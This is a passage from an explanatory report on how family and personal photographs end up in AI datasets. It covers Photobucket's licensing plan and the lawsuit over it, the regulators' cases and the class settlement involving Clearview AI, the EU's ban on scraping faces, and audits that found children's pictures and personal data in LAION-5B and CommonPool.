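People could still opt out after the 45 days, but only from future sales. The licence did not cover private albums, so fewer of the 13 billion items were on offer than Leonard's interview suggested. The phrase about subsequent uses made the permission broad enough to cover products derived from training, such as face recognition.

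Photobucket's email was more open than the pop-up in the Ever app, which never mentioned training. But Photobucket treated a lack of response as consent, while Everalbum had treated it as refusal in Illinois and Europe. Anyone who wanted to refuse also had to download years of pictures first or lose them.

### Whether anyone bought the photographs

No sale is publicly known. Photobucket would not name the companies it was talking to, citing commercial confidentiality, according to Boing Boing's *Photobucket archives may sell for billions to train AI* (2024). In November 2024 it told Mac Pierce, a Chicago artist with an old account, in an email that it might already have sold his data for AI training and could not retrieve anything it had shared, according to *MySpace-Era Website Photobucket Sued for Selling User’s Biometric Data* by his lawyers, Loevy & Loevy.

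The company later gave the plaintiffs declarations that it had not licensed images for biometric analysis or for generating AI images, and did not intend to, according to its court motion (Photobucket, 2025). These are better evidence than the November email, which sounds like a standard notice. As the motion summarises them, however, they would not rule out a licence to train, for example, a model that writes captions. Outsiders also have no way to check them, and a transfer can stay secret for a long time, as OkCupid's to Clarifai did for almost five years.

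Photobucket has since dropped the plan from its published policies. By April 2026 its biometric policy stated that it did not sell or otherwise profit from uploads. In August it added that it did not license them or use them to train AI, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Biometric Information Privacy Policy* (2026), which compares the two versions. The new policy covers a renamed service, Groupsy by Photobucket. Too Long Didn't Read's *Terms of Use* (2026) notes that pictures that were public before February 2024 may remain under the licence terms in force when they were uploaded. This probably helps users who uploaded pictures in 2008, since according to the complaint the old contracts contained no consent to machine learning. It is less helpful to users who uploaded pictures after October 2023.

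### The lawsuit

Pierce and three others sued Photobucket in a federal court in Colorado on 11 December 2024. According to *Photobucket Facing Lawsuit Over Plan to Sell 13 Billion User Photos*, they want to represent both everybody who uploaded photographs between 1 January 2003 and 1 May 2024 and everybody who appears in an uploaded photograph but never opened an account. The second group could be several times larger than the first. For comparison, the average Flickr account in MegaFace supplied pictures of 14 people.

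The plaintiffs made eleven claims, including some against the unknown buyers. The main ones fall into three groups:

- **Biometric claims.** Photobucket planned to profit from people's face data without the written release that BIPA, the Illinois law, requires. The plaintiffs also cited laws in six other states.
- **Copyright-information claims.** Section 1202(b) of US copyright law forbids removing details such as the photographer's name from a work, or distributing copies while knowing that someone has removed them. The plaintiffs expected this to happen to their pictures once AI companies had them.
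- **Consumer claims.** The 2024 emails misled users about what they would be accepting.

They also sued for breach of contract and unjust enrichment. Courthouse News' *Photobucket users and subjects sue to stop images from being sold* reports that they asked the court to stop the licensing and award up to $5,000 for each intentional violation.

Photobucket's general defence was that nothing had happened yet and the plaintiffs were suing over a fear. On the copyright information claims, it argued that the plaintiffs had not identified a single credit, watermark or notice on their own pictures. This is a real weakness in those claims, because Photobucket could not have removed a credit that was never there. On the email claims, it relied on the timing argument described above, but that does not help with the July email, which announced the new terms directly.

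Photobucket's argument about biometrics matters most for other archives. BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, and Photobucket argued that storing or licensing photographs therefore can't violate the Act. If anyone measured the faces, it would be the buyer. If courts accept this, the company that deals with the users won't count as collecting biometric data, and the buyer that does collect it may be beyond the Act's reach in another state, as in the Flickr lawsuits.

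The defence is in tension with Photobucket's own documents. In its July email, the company described what it might sell as "your Biometric Information contained in your Public User Uploaded Content". Its 2026 policy counts an ordinary photograph of a face as biometric information, except where a law defines the term more narrowly. Photobucket can consistently use a broad definition in a policy and a narrow one in court, but a user reading the email would still have understood that the company was proposing to sell face data.

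### The March 2026 ruling

In his ruling of 10 March 2026, Judge Philip Brimmer first considered standing, the requirement that someone suing in federal court has suffered harm or is about to. Goldman reports that Brimmer found the plaintiffs had standing to seek an order against Photobucket but not damages. This fits a threatened sale, which a court can prevent but which has not yet harmed anyone. The ruling also removed the financial incentive to bring such lawsuits.

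Photobucket also wanted the dispute to go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, because its 2024 terms required it. Brimmer therefore had to decide which of the four plaintiffs had accepted those terms.

| Plaintiff | Terms originally accepted | Last use of the site | Must arbitrate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Pierce | 2008 | 2014 | No |
| Niki Hughes | 2006 | 2011 at the latest | Yes, except the copyright-information claims |
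| Valerie Cumming | 2013 | 2013 at the latest | No |
| Sean Hughes | None | Never had an account | No |

Under the 2008 terms, Pierce would accept any changes by his "continued use" of the site. Brimmer held that a reasonable person would not think someone was still using a site if he had left photographs there but had not logged in for nearly ten years. Cumming won for much the same reason, because her terms tied acceptance to using the site after a change.

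Niki Hughes had done no more than Pierce, but her 2006 terms "advised" users to check the website periodically for changes. Brimmer read this as an obligation, so he reasoned that she should have known about the 2024 terms. Under those terms, not opting out within 45 days counted as acceptance. Hughes did not opt out, so he held that she had agreed.

Goldman finds this hard to defend, and he has a good point. Pierce's terms also included a sentence on the importance of reviewing the agreement regularly, but the judge gave it no weight. Goldman is not persuaded by two other possible explanations, that California law governed Hughes's contract while Colorado law governed Pierce's, and that Hughes admitted receiving emails about the changes. Photobucket also emailed Pierce in 2024. His lawyers describe some emails that asked him to reactivate, unlock or delete his account, and one, sent in November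 after the 45 days had ended, that said his data might already have been sold for AI training. If Hughes had read an email and ignored it, there would be a reasonable case for holding her to the changes. But she says she paid no attention to the emails, and the judge's main reason was that a prudent person would still have been checking the terms of a website she had abandoned thirteen years earlier, which hardly anyone does.

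Even the dates when these users joined Photobucket are uncertain. Photobucket said in its motion that Pierce and Hughes both alleged joining in 2011, but the judge applied terms from different years to them. The parties disagreed about when Cumming opened her account.

The arbitration clause excluded intellectual property claims, so Hughes's copyright-information claims remained in court. Judge Brimmer paused the whole case until Hughes's arbitration ends, because the two sets of claims overlap and the arbitrator's findings might affect what the court can decide. Goldman does not see why the other three plaintiffs have to wait, since an arbitrator's decision about Hughes will not bind them.

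This pause explains why published accounts of the ruling conflict. Law360's *Pierce et al v. Photobucket, Inc* and *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, from the law firm Olshan, both describe the suit as largely able to move forward. Most of the claims do survive, but nobody can pursue them in court for now. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) correctly reports the stay, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (2026) quotes the passage ordering it. Brimmer also closed the case administratively, which takes it off the court's active list without dismissing it. Any party can ask to reopen it for good cause. By early December 2026, no later ruling had been reported, and no court had finally decided whether the licensing plan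 broke any law.

### Can continued storage count as consent?

In Photobucket's defense, online services change, and a company can't maintain a separate contract for each year's new users. Users accept clauses that allow changes, and courts often enforce those clauses. In 2020 a federal judge in Illinois held a user of the photo-printing site Shutterfly to an arbitration clause that the company had added after she joined and amended after she sued (Wood, 2020, *Shutterfly User Must Arbitrate Ill. Biometric Privacy Claim*). Photobucket also emailed people about the AI training and gave them a deadline, rather than only posting its changes. It was still storing their pictures, often for free, and if it could never change the terms for dormant users, its safest course might be to delete their albums.

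This is a good argument for letting a company change the terms of storage. A user who leaves pictures on a server for a decade can hardly object if the company starts charging or closes the account. But National Law Review's *Unilaterally Amended Arbitration Clauses Permissible* explains that the judge relied on the Shutterfly user's continued use of the site. A dormant Photobucket user does nothing, because the company does the storing. The 45-day rule would treat even an account holder who died in 2015 as having agreed in September 2024 to the sale of face measurements.

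Many of the Ever users who answered a direct question refused, which suggests that silence is also poor evidence of what living users want. Photobucket could have asked its users and licensed only the albums of those who said yes. It may not have done so because it would have had far fewer photographs to sell.

The standard for accepting a contract also differs from the standard for consenting to biometric use. Brimmer decided whether Hughes had accepted the terms by considering how a reasonable person would have understood her position. Biometric use requires her own informed consent, and BIPA requires a written release. A person can therefore lose the right to a court hearing through silence without having released her face data. The arbitrator may have to decide whether Hughes released hers.

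### Sean Hughes and the other people shown

Sean Hughes never had an account, but Niki Hughes uploaded photographs of him. Brimmer held that no version of the terms made Sean Hughes a third-party beneficiary (someone outside a contract whom it is intended to benefit), so the arbitration clause did not apply to him. This does not settle whether Photobucket could have licensed pictures of his face. But if an uploader's contract can't force him into arbitration, it is difficult to see how it could supply his consent to biometric use.

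Being outside the contract also hurts him, because he probably can't sue over the promises Photobucket made in it. He has to rely on laws such as BIPA, which the Ninth Circuit in *Zellmer v. Meta* read as protecting people who are not customers, and he faces the argument that BIPA doesn't cover photographs. He also had no way to opt out. Niki Hughes could have opted out by giving up her whole account, but that would not have removed pictures of him from anyone else's.

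The best argument for letting uploaders consent for everyone in their pictures is practical. Photobucket does not know who those people are, and to find and ask them, it would probably have to run face recognition on the whole archive, a larger intrusion than many of them would want. The uploader usually knows who they are. Photobucket's current policy follows this reasoning and makes users responsible for getting any permission they need from other people in their pictures. This is sensible for storing photos and sharing them among friends. The company's face-sorting feature now runs only on the user's own device.

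Relying on users to get consent from the people in their photos does not work for a sale to AI companies. A user in 2008 could not have asked wedding guests to approve a use that none of them had heard of, and few users would track the guests down sixteen years later because of an email from Photobucket. The difficulty of reaching these people is a reason to leave their pictures out of the sale, which Photobucket could do without deleting any albums.

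## Clearview AI and the data protection regulators

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, had no relationship with most of the people whose photographs it used, whereas Photobucket had a contract with each of its uploaders and could email them. Clearview copied the photographs from other companies' websites and built a search engine that takes a picture of a stranger and returns other pictures of that person. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia have found that it broke privacy law. Their decisions directly address whether anyone may use a publicly viewable photograph for biometric purposes.

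### What Clearview collects and computes

A detailed official description is in the CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), the French data protection authority's decision against the company. The system works in three steps:

1. A program goes through freely accessible web pages and copies every image with a face in it. The sources include social networks, blogs, employers' staff pages and YouTube videos. On a social network, it takes whatever a visitor who is not logged in can see.
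2. Clearview computes an embedding of each face and stores it with the image and the address of the page.
3. A customer uploads a picture of someone, and the software returns the stored photographs with the closest embeddings, each with a link to its source.

Clearview does not filter out children. The CNIL found that the company excluded only a few hundred web addresses, all associated with popular adult sites. If a mother publicly posts pictures of a birthday party, photos of her child and the other guests can end up in the database.

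The links often supply names, so Clearview does not need them. They may lead to the person's own account, a news article or an employer's website, which together can show where someone works, whom they know and what they believe. The company may soon automate this research too. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into research on a person's background and associates.

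Clearview's collection has grown quickly. The plaintiffs in the American lawsuit alleged that the company had scraped more than three billion photographs, and the CNIL counted over twenty billion in 2022. Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024) put the figure at thirty billion by September 2024.

### Which faces trained the network

All these photographs form Clearview's gallery. Much less is documented about the faces Clearview used to train the network that computes the embeddings. The CNIL described the gallery in detail but not the training set. Clearview may have used MegaFace, which its head had requested, or its own scraped pictures, after grouping the faces from each social media account as MegaFace's makers did with Flickr accounts.

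The CNIL ordered Clearview to delete the personal data of people in France but, unlike the FTC in the Everalbum case, did not mention the network. Clearview could have obeyed the order in full and still argued that it could keep using a network trained partly on French faces.

### Seven regulators' decisions

Under the GDPR, a company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it is based. Clearview has no office in the EU, so each member state's regulator could act against it separately.

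| Authority | Date | Finding | Fine | Deletion order | Obeyed or paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal and three provinces) | February 2021 | No consent, improper purpose | None | Yes, from the provinces in December 2021 | Clearview had left Canada in 2020, but fought the orders in court |
| Australia | October 2021 | No consent, unfair collection | None | Yes | Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023; no public proof of deletion |
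| Italy | February 2022 | No legal basis | €20m | Yes | No payment reported |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Unlawful scraping | £7.5m | Yes | Still in dispute |
| Greece | July 2022 | No legal basis | €20m | Yes | Unpaid in September 2024 |
| France | October 2022 | No legal basis, access and erasure requests mishandled | €20m, plus €5.2m for disobedience | Yes | Unpaid in September 2024; no proof of deletion |
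| Netherlands | May 2024 | No legal basis, unlawful use of biometric data | €30.5m | Four orders to end the violations | Clearview calls the decision unenforceable |

For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. Clearview would not tell the CNIL its turnover. Press reports had valued the whole company at €130 million in early 2021, so €20 million was almost certainly the maximum.

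### Public photographs and consent

The CNIL reasoned that a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if it is public, and that an embedding made from it is separate, biometric data. A company therefore needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds to use them. Clearview had not asked for consent, had no contract with the people shown, had no legal duty to collect their faces, and was not protecting anyone's life. The CNIL also refused to treat the work as a public task, because Clearview did it for profit, whoever its customers were.

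The remaining ground was "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the intrusion. The CNIL considered what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts a holiday picture may expect strangers to look at it occasionally, but would not expect a company they had never heard of to measure their face and sell searches for it to the police. The CNIL held that Clearview's commercial interest did not justify this.

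The CNIL cited earlier European guidance that it may help a company's case if people published the data expecting further use, such as research. Under this approach, public visibility can be one factor to weigh, but it does not replace consent.

Regulators applying other laws reached much the same conclusion. Canada's commissioners held that pictures on social media were not "publicly available" in the narrow sense that removes the need for consent, and Australia's commissioner held that people do not consent to biometric collection by posting a photograph. The Dutch authority went further than the French one and found that Clearview had also broken the GDPR's special rule on biometric data, according to the European Data Protection Board's online notice *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

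The CNIL was mostly considering people who had published their own pictures or agreed to let someone else publish them. Its argument is stronger for a person pictured in a cousin's album, who did not choose how visible the picture would be.

Clearview sent the CNIL no defence, so the decision does not address the best argument for Clearview, which is that ordinary search engines also copy public pages without asking. If that is lawful for text and pictures, it is not obvious why it should be unlawful for faces. In 2025, a judge in Alberta accepted the provincial commissioner's view that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable, but held that the province's narrow exception for public information violated freedom of expression, partly because it would also restrict ordinary search engines.

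I think Clearview differs from an ordinary search engine in what it computes. An ordinary search engine finds a photograph mainly through the words around it, so a guest whom nobody named in a wedding picture is hard to find. Clearview can find that guest from a security camera image. A rule against computing face embeddings without consent would stop this without affecting ordinary search engines.

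### The unpaid fines

The CNIL gave Clearview two months to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied. In April 2023 the CNIL imposed a penalty of €5.2 million, equal to 52 days, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023).

Clearview maintains it is not subject to the GDPR because it has no presence in the EU, Compliance Week reports. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision in time and so lost the right to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). Clearview's chief legal officer said the decision is "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable".

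European regulators may be unable to enforce their penalties against Clearview. The company has no known European assets for them to seize, and American courts generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments. The regulators have had more influence over potential customers. The Dutch authority, for example, warned organizations in the Netherlands that they were not allowed to use the service. Such warnings may keep Clearview's product out of Europe, but they don't remove Europeans' faces from the database that American police search.

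Individuals, too, have struggled to get answers from Clearview. One French complainant had to send seven letters over more than four months before the company answered her request for her data, and the answer was incomplete. Clearview also asked her for a copy of her identity document, although she had already sent a photograph.

In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors that could expose Clearview's managers to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts the ignored European fines at about €100 million in total, but its headline overstates what happened in Austria, because only prosecutors can bring charges and noyb had only asked them to act. The threat is more personal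 than a fine, since a manager wanted in Austria might have to avoid travelling to Europe.

### The UK dispute over jurisdiction

In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which cancelled both measures in October 2023 without deciding whether the scraping was lawful.

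The case depended on two limits to the GDPR and its British version. The first is territorial. They cover a company based abroad if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview met this test. The second limit excludes some types of activity. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) reports that Clearview won on this point because its only customers were foreign police and security agencies and their contractors.

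The ICO appealed and won in October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. It does not protect a private company just because its customers are foreign governments doing a state's work.

They also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly. It includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that someone might later use to profile a person, even if a different organization does the profiling and no human is watching. A company is also covered if its processing is related to monitoring by its customers.

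The ruling on customers seems right to me, since otherwise a company could avoid European privacy law by choosing whom it sells to. The ruling on monitoring is easier to dispute, because it treats storage as monitoring because of what may happen later. The CNIL's reason was more concrete, that each Clearview search produces a profile of photographs and their source pages, and a customer who repeats the search can see what has changed.

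The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified, but in December 2025 it let Clearview appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing is related to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. By early December 2026, no judgment had been reported.

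In *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Burt (2026) reports that Clearview argued its technology does not monitor behaviour and that having to delete the data could end its business. Clearview sells to American police, but deleting British faces could still ruin it, possibly because it could not easily pick them out from tens of billions of images. It collected the faces without recording whose they are, and a scraped photograph usually carries no reliable record of where the person lives.

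The territorial test may also matter to companies that only train models. An American laboratory that scraped British family photographs, trained a network on them and kept no gallery of faces could argue that it monitored nobody. The Upper Tribunal's broad reading might still cover the laboratory if it sold the network as a tool for identifying people, but no court has decided this.

### A settlement paid in shares

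In the United States, people whose faces were in the database sued Clearview in several class actions, which a judicial panel combined in a federal court in Illinois. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so in 2023 the two sides agreed to give the class what amounted to a 23% stake in the company. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), the opinion of the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, sets out the terms.

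The class would be paid if Clearview listed its shares on a stock exchange, merged or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the class's stake or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the settlement's final approval. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the company was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which would make the stake worth $51.75 million.

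Illinois residents would get ten shares of this money each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The number of claimants was unknown. If 1% of each state's population took part, about 125,000 people from Illinois, 670,000 from the other three named states and 2.6 million from the rest of the country would hold 7.2 million shares, worth about $7.20 each before legal fees. An Illinois resident would receive $72, far below BIPA's minimum of $1,000, and a Texan would receive $7.

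Loevy, whose firm also represents the plaintiffs suing Photobucket, defended the settlement in Fortune (2024). He said victims would share in any future gains and so recover some ownership of their biometrics. But they would not regain control of them, because Clearview accepted no new limits on its business. People in the class would also earn more if Clearview sold more searches of their faces.

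Two members of the class objected to the settlement. Their lawyers at Public Citizen describe it in *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* as requiring people to endorse the activity they had called unlawful. A group of states also considered the settlement unfair because it did not order Clearview to stop using class members' biometric data. They wanted everyone in the country to at least be able to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

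The district court approved the settlement in March 2025. The appeals court overturned that approval on 13 July 2026, but Judge Hamilton, writing for the court, rejected the objection to paying class members in equity. He reasoned that a payment that depends on Clearview's success is uncertain, but a large judgment could have bankrupted the company and left the class with almost nothing. He also held that a fair settlement did not have to restrict Clearview's business. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union already barred the company from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and required an opt-out for Illinois residents.

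The settlement failed because of how the lawyers had divided the money. Every class representative who approved it came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had negotiated for the people who would get one share. All eight original representatives had refused the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them with four others. Hamilton held only that the court could not tell whether the 10:5:1 ratio was fair. The case went back to the district court, where the parties may negotiate a similar settlement with separate representation for people outside those four states.

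The opinion also shows how differently American law treats public photographs. Outside the four states, the class relied mainly on a claim of unjust enrichment. Hamilton called this claim speculative and noted that the plaintiffs did not accuse Clearview of hacking or trickery, only of scraping and analysing pictures that were already public. In France, the fact that the pictures were public had not given Clearview a legal basis for scraping and analysing them.

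### The EU's ban on scraping faces

Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is aimed at businesses like Clearview's. It prohibits selling or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security camera footage. Unlike the GDPR, it does not let a company defend the practice by claiming a legitimate interest. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August of that year the maximum fine has been €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

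The ban covers only "untargeted" scraping of "facial images", so it does not apply to a search for pictures of one particular person or to voice recordings. It also seems not to require a company to delete a database that it finished before February 2025 and no longer expands, although the GDPR still applies to the data in it.

The EU AI Act may not cover Clearview's current business. It applies to foreign companies if they supply an AI system in the EU or if someone uses the system's output there. If Clearview copies a photograph of a teenager in France to sell searches to police in Ohio, it isn't clear that either condition is met. The CNIL reads the GDPR as covering this case because the teenager is in France.

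The ban's largest gap for personal photographs concerns training. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explained that the ban does not cover face databases used only to train or test models if the people in them are not identified. This follows from the ban's wording, which covers databases for recognizing people, not training sets. But developers lose nothing by leaving people unidentified, since identity labels can be numbers. A new dataset like MegaFace, scraped from European family albums, would probably fall outside the ban and leave its makers answerable only under the GDPR.

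By early December 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have fined anyone under the ban.

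## Family photographs in LAION-5B and CommonPool

Clearview searched the public web for faces, while the makers of general image models searched it for any picture with text describing it. These models, which include generators that produce a picture from a written prompt, learn from pictures paired with captions. Their makers therefore collected family photographs along with product shots and landscapes.

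Most of the public evidence comes from two collections of image-text pairs. LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in March 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, and the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have disclosed training on parts of it. In April 2023 researchers released a successor, DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs. Neither collection was filtered by licence, unlike Yahoo's YFCC100M, which was limited to Creative Commons pictures.

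### From a family blog to a trained model

Suppose a father in Brazil wrote a blog post in 2012 about his daughter's birthday. He added a photograph and gave it the alt text "Ana Souza, 4, blows out her candles", in Portuguese. Alt text is a description in a page's code, which software can read aloud to blind visitors. Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describes how LAION built its dataset, and Ana's picture could have passed through it like this:

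1. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, saved a copy of the blog post's code, including the address of the picture and the alt text.
2. LAION's software searched the archive for images with alt text and tried to detect the language. If the father had written only "Ana Souza", the picture would probably have joined about a billion others with no clear language, many of which had little more than the name of a person or place as their text.
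3. The software downloaded the picture and checked that it matched the text. It used a version of CLIP, a model that computes embeddings for both pictures and texts, and kept non-English pairs whose two embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.26. LAION discarded about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates, so an accurate description made a family photograph more likely to stay in.
4. LAION added a row to a table, with the picture's address, its caption, its dimensions and a few scores, such as the estimated probability of a watermark. The row contained neither the picture nor the address of the blog post.
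5. A developer downloaded the table and ran a script that fetched the picture from the blog's server. Ten computers could fetch all 5.85 billion pictures in a week.
6. The developer trained an image generator. In the usual method, the training program adds random noise to Ana's picture, gives the network the noisy version and the caption, and adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at removing the noise.

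LAION says its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". The dataset tables contain no images, but LAION had to download every picture to compare it with its caption. It also published an embedding of each picture and a search index made from the embeddings.

As with YFCC100M, if Ana's father deletes the photograph, the link stops working but the row with her name and age stays in the table. The row also leaves out the address of the blog post, so a developer can't easily find out who posted the picture or what that person allowed.

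Beaumont recommended the dataset for research and advised against building finished commercial products with it, but the licence for the table did not forbid that use.

### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

In June 2024, the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs in LAION-5B of children from at least ten Brazilian states. One showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the data embedded in the file gave both girls' names, as well as the name and exact location of the hospital where the baby had been born nine years earlier.

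Three weeks later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs, from every Australian state and territory. One showed two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. Its caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch found no other information about the boys online.

Schools and photographers hired by families, rather than parents, had posted some of these pictures. Many of the pictures did not turn up in an online search. One was a frame from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams, which its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of YouTube's search results. Few strangers would have come across such pictures, but LAION-5B listed them in a table that anyone could download.

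These findings do not reveal how many children are in the dataset. For each country, Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 pairs, and it almost certainly did not pick them at random. By Beaumont's count, about 88 million pairs have Portuguese text, so a random 5,850 would include only about 88 of them, on all kinds of subjects. Human Rights Watch found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, so it must have looked specifically for children. Scaling up that figure to the whole dataset would therefore give a misleading estimate of about 170 million. The organization is surely right that it found only a small part of what is there.

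LAION confirmed that the pictures were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It denied that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the public web, which it considered the most effective protection.

LAION's denial that image generators could reproduce training pictures was too sweeping. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) cites experiments in which researchers extracted more than a thousand training pictures from generators, some of them almost identical to the originals. That is very few compared with the billions of pictures in these datasets, so a generator is unlikely to reproduce any particular family's photograph, but LAION could not rule it out.

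LAION's advice about the public web makes sense at least for one kind of harm, the misuse of pictures taken directly from websites and social media. Human Rights Watch reported that at least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne had been victims of sexually explicit deepfakes, or realistic fake images, made from pictures on their social media profiles. Those pictures did not need to be in LAION-5B, because a generator trained on other children can alter a new child's photograph. Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) states that Australia's online safety regulator received over 100 reports in three months about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff with pictures from the schools' own websites and social media. Taking a picture offline makes this misuse harder, but removing only its link from a dataset does not. However,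 families cannot take down a picture they do not know about, and many want their relatives to be able to see the ones they posted.

### Re-LAION-5B

LAION had already withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected abuse images and, separately, the 399 links to children's pictures that Human Rights Watch had sent.

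LAION wrote that only some of the 399 links led to private information, but that it removed them all as a precaution. It may not have counted a child's face as private when no name or place came with it. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal and counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, about two per photograph.

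People who still have the old table can clean it by deleting every row that is missing from the new one. They cannot tell from this which rows linked to abuse images or to pictures of the reported children, because LAION removed tens of millions of other rows at the same time. This is sensible, since a separate list of those rows would have directed people to the pictures LAION wanted to hide.

### The CommonPool audit

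Hong and colleagues studied a random sample of CommonPool, so their counts can support estimates for the whole dataset. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest version, which has 12.8 million randomly chosen image-caption pairs, or 0.1% of the total. They used software to flag possible personal information in the captions and in any text visible in the images, then checked flagged examples by hand because the software made many mistakes.

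Hong and colleagues found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. One photograph showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and medical condition. They note that such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, and that parents may have agreed to publication there. That agreement would not have covered training an image model.

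Children's websites were a minor source of photographs of children. The researchers examined 315 samples from sites in certification schemes under US children's privacy rules, and only 14 showed a child's face. Samples from a broader group of child-friendly sites mostly showed toys and cartoons. Photographs of children are more likely to come from ordinary blogs, news sites and image hosts, so excluding children's websites would do little to protect children.

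Many picture files also carried Exif data, which are details stored by a camera or editing program, and CommonPool's download script saves them by default. About 102,000 files in the sample had a location field. The researchers checked 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the files with coordinates also contained someone's full name. If the same shares hold throughout, the full dataset links to about 29 million pictures with exact locations, of which about 1.7 million also include a person's name. A photograph of a birthday party at home could therefore reveal the family's address.

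### How many faces the blurring missed

To protect people, CommonPool's makers ran a free face detector called SCRFD on every picture and recorded the position of each detected face in the table. The download script uses these positions to blur the faces. In the makers' own tests, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.8% for Amazon's commercial Rekognition.

To estimate how many pictures the blurring had missed, Hong and colleagues took 100,000 random samples and ran Rekognition on them. It found faces in 1,445 pictures in which SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854. Another 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 were false alarms. The estimate for the full dataset follows from the share of confirmed faces:

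p = 854 / 100,000 = 0.00854

0.00854 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million pictures

A different random sample would have given a slightly different count. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

√(p(1 − p) / 100,000) ≈ 0.00029, or about 3.7 million pictures

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 102 million to 117 million. Hong and colleagues made several estimates in the same study, which raises the chance that at least one interval is wrong. They therefore widened every interval. The widened interval here runs from 100 million to 119 million, so they write that the blurring missed at least 100 million pictures of human faces.

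This figure leaves out photographs in which SCRFD found at least one face but missed others, such as a party picture with nine children's faces blurred and one left clear. It also leaves out pictures whose faces both detectors missed.

However, most of the 100 million pictures would be of little use for recognizing anyone. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, whereas ArcFace uses crops of 112 by 112. Some links have also stopped working, and 21.4% of the sampled pictures failed to download in April 2025. If the 100,000 samples were all pictures that still loaded, someone downloading the whole dataset that month would have received about 86 million pictures with missed faces.

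Of the 854 pictures, 48 clearly showed a child under 13, which by the same arithmetic suggests about 6 million in the full dataset. A name appeared with 52 of the 854, and a location with 155. The faces SCRFD missed were on average smaller and darker than the ones it caught, and Rekognition estimated them to be younger. Rekognition's age estimates are unreliable, but if they are right here, the blurring works less well for younger people, who need it most.

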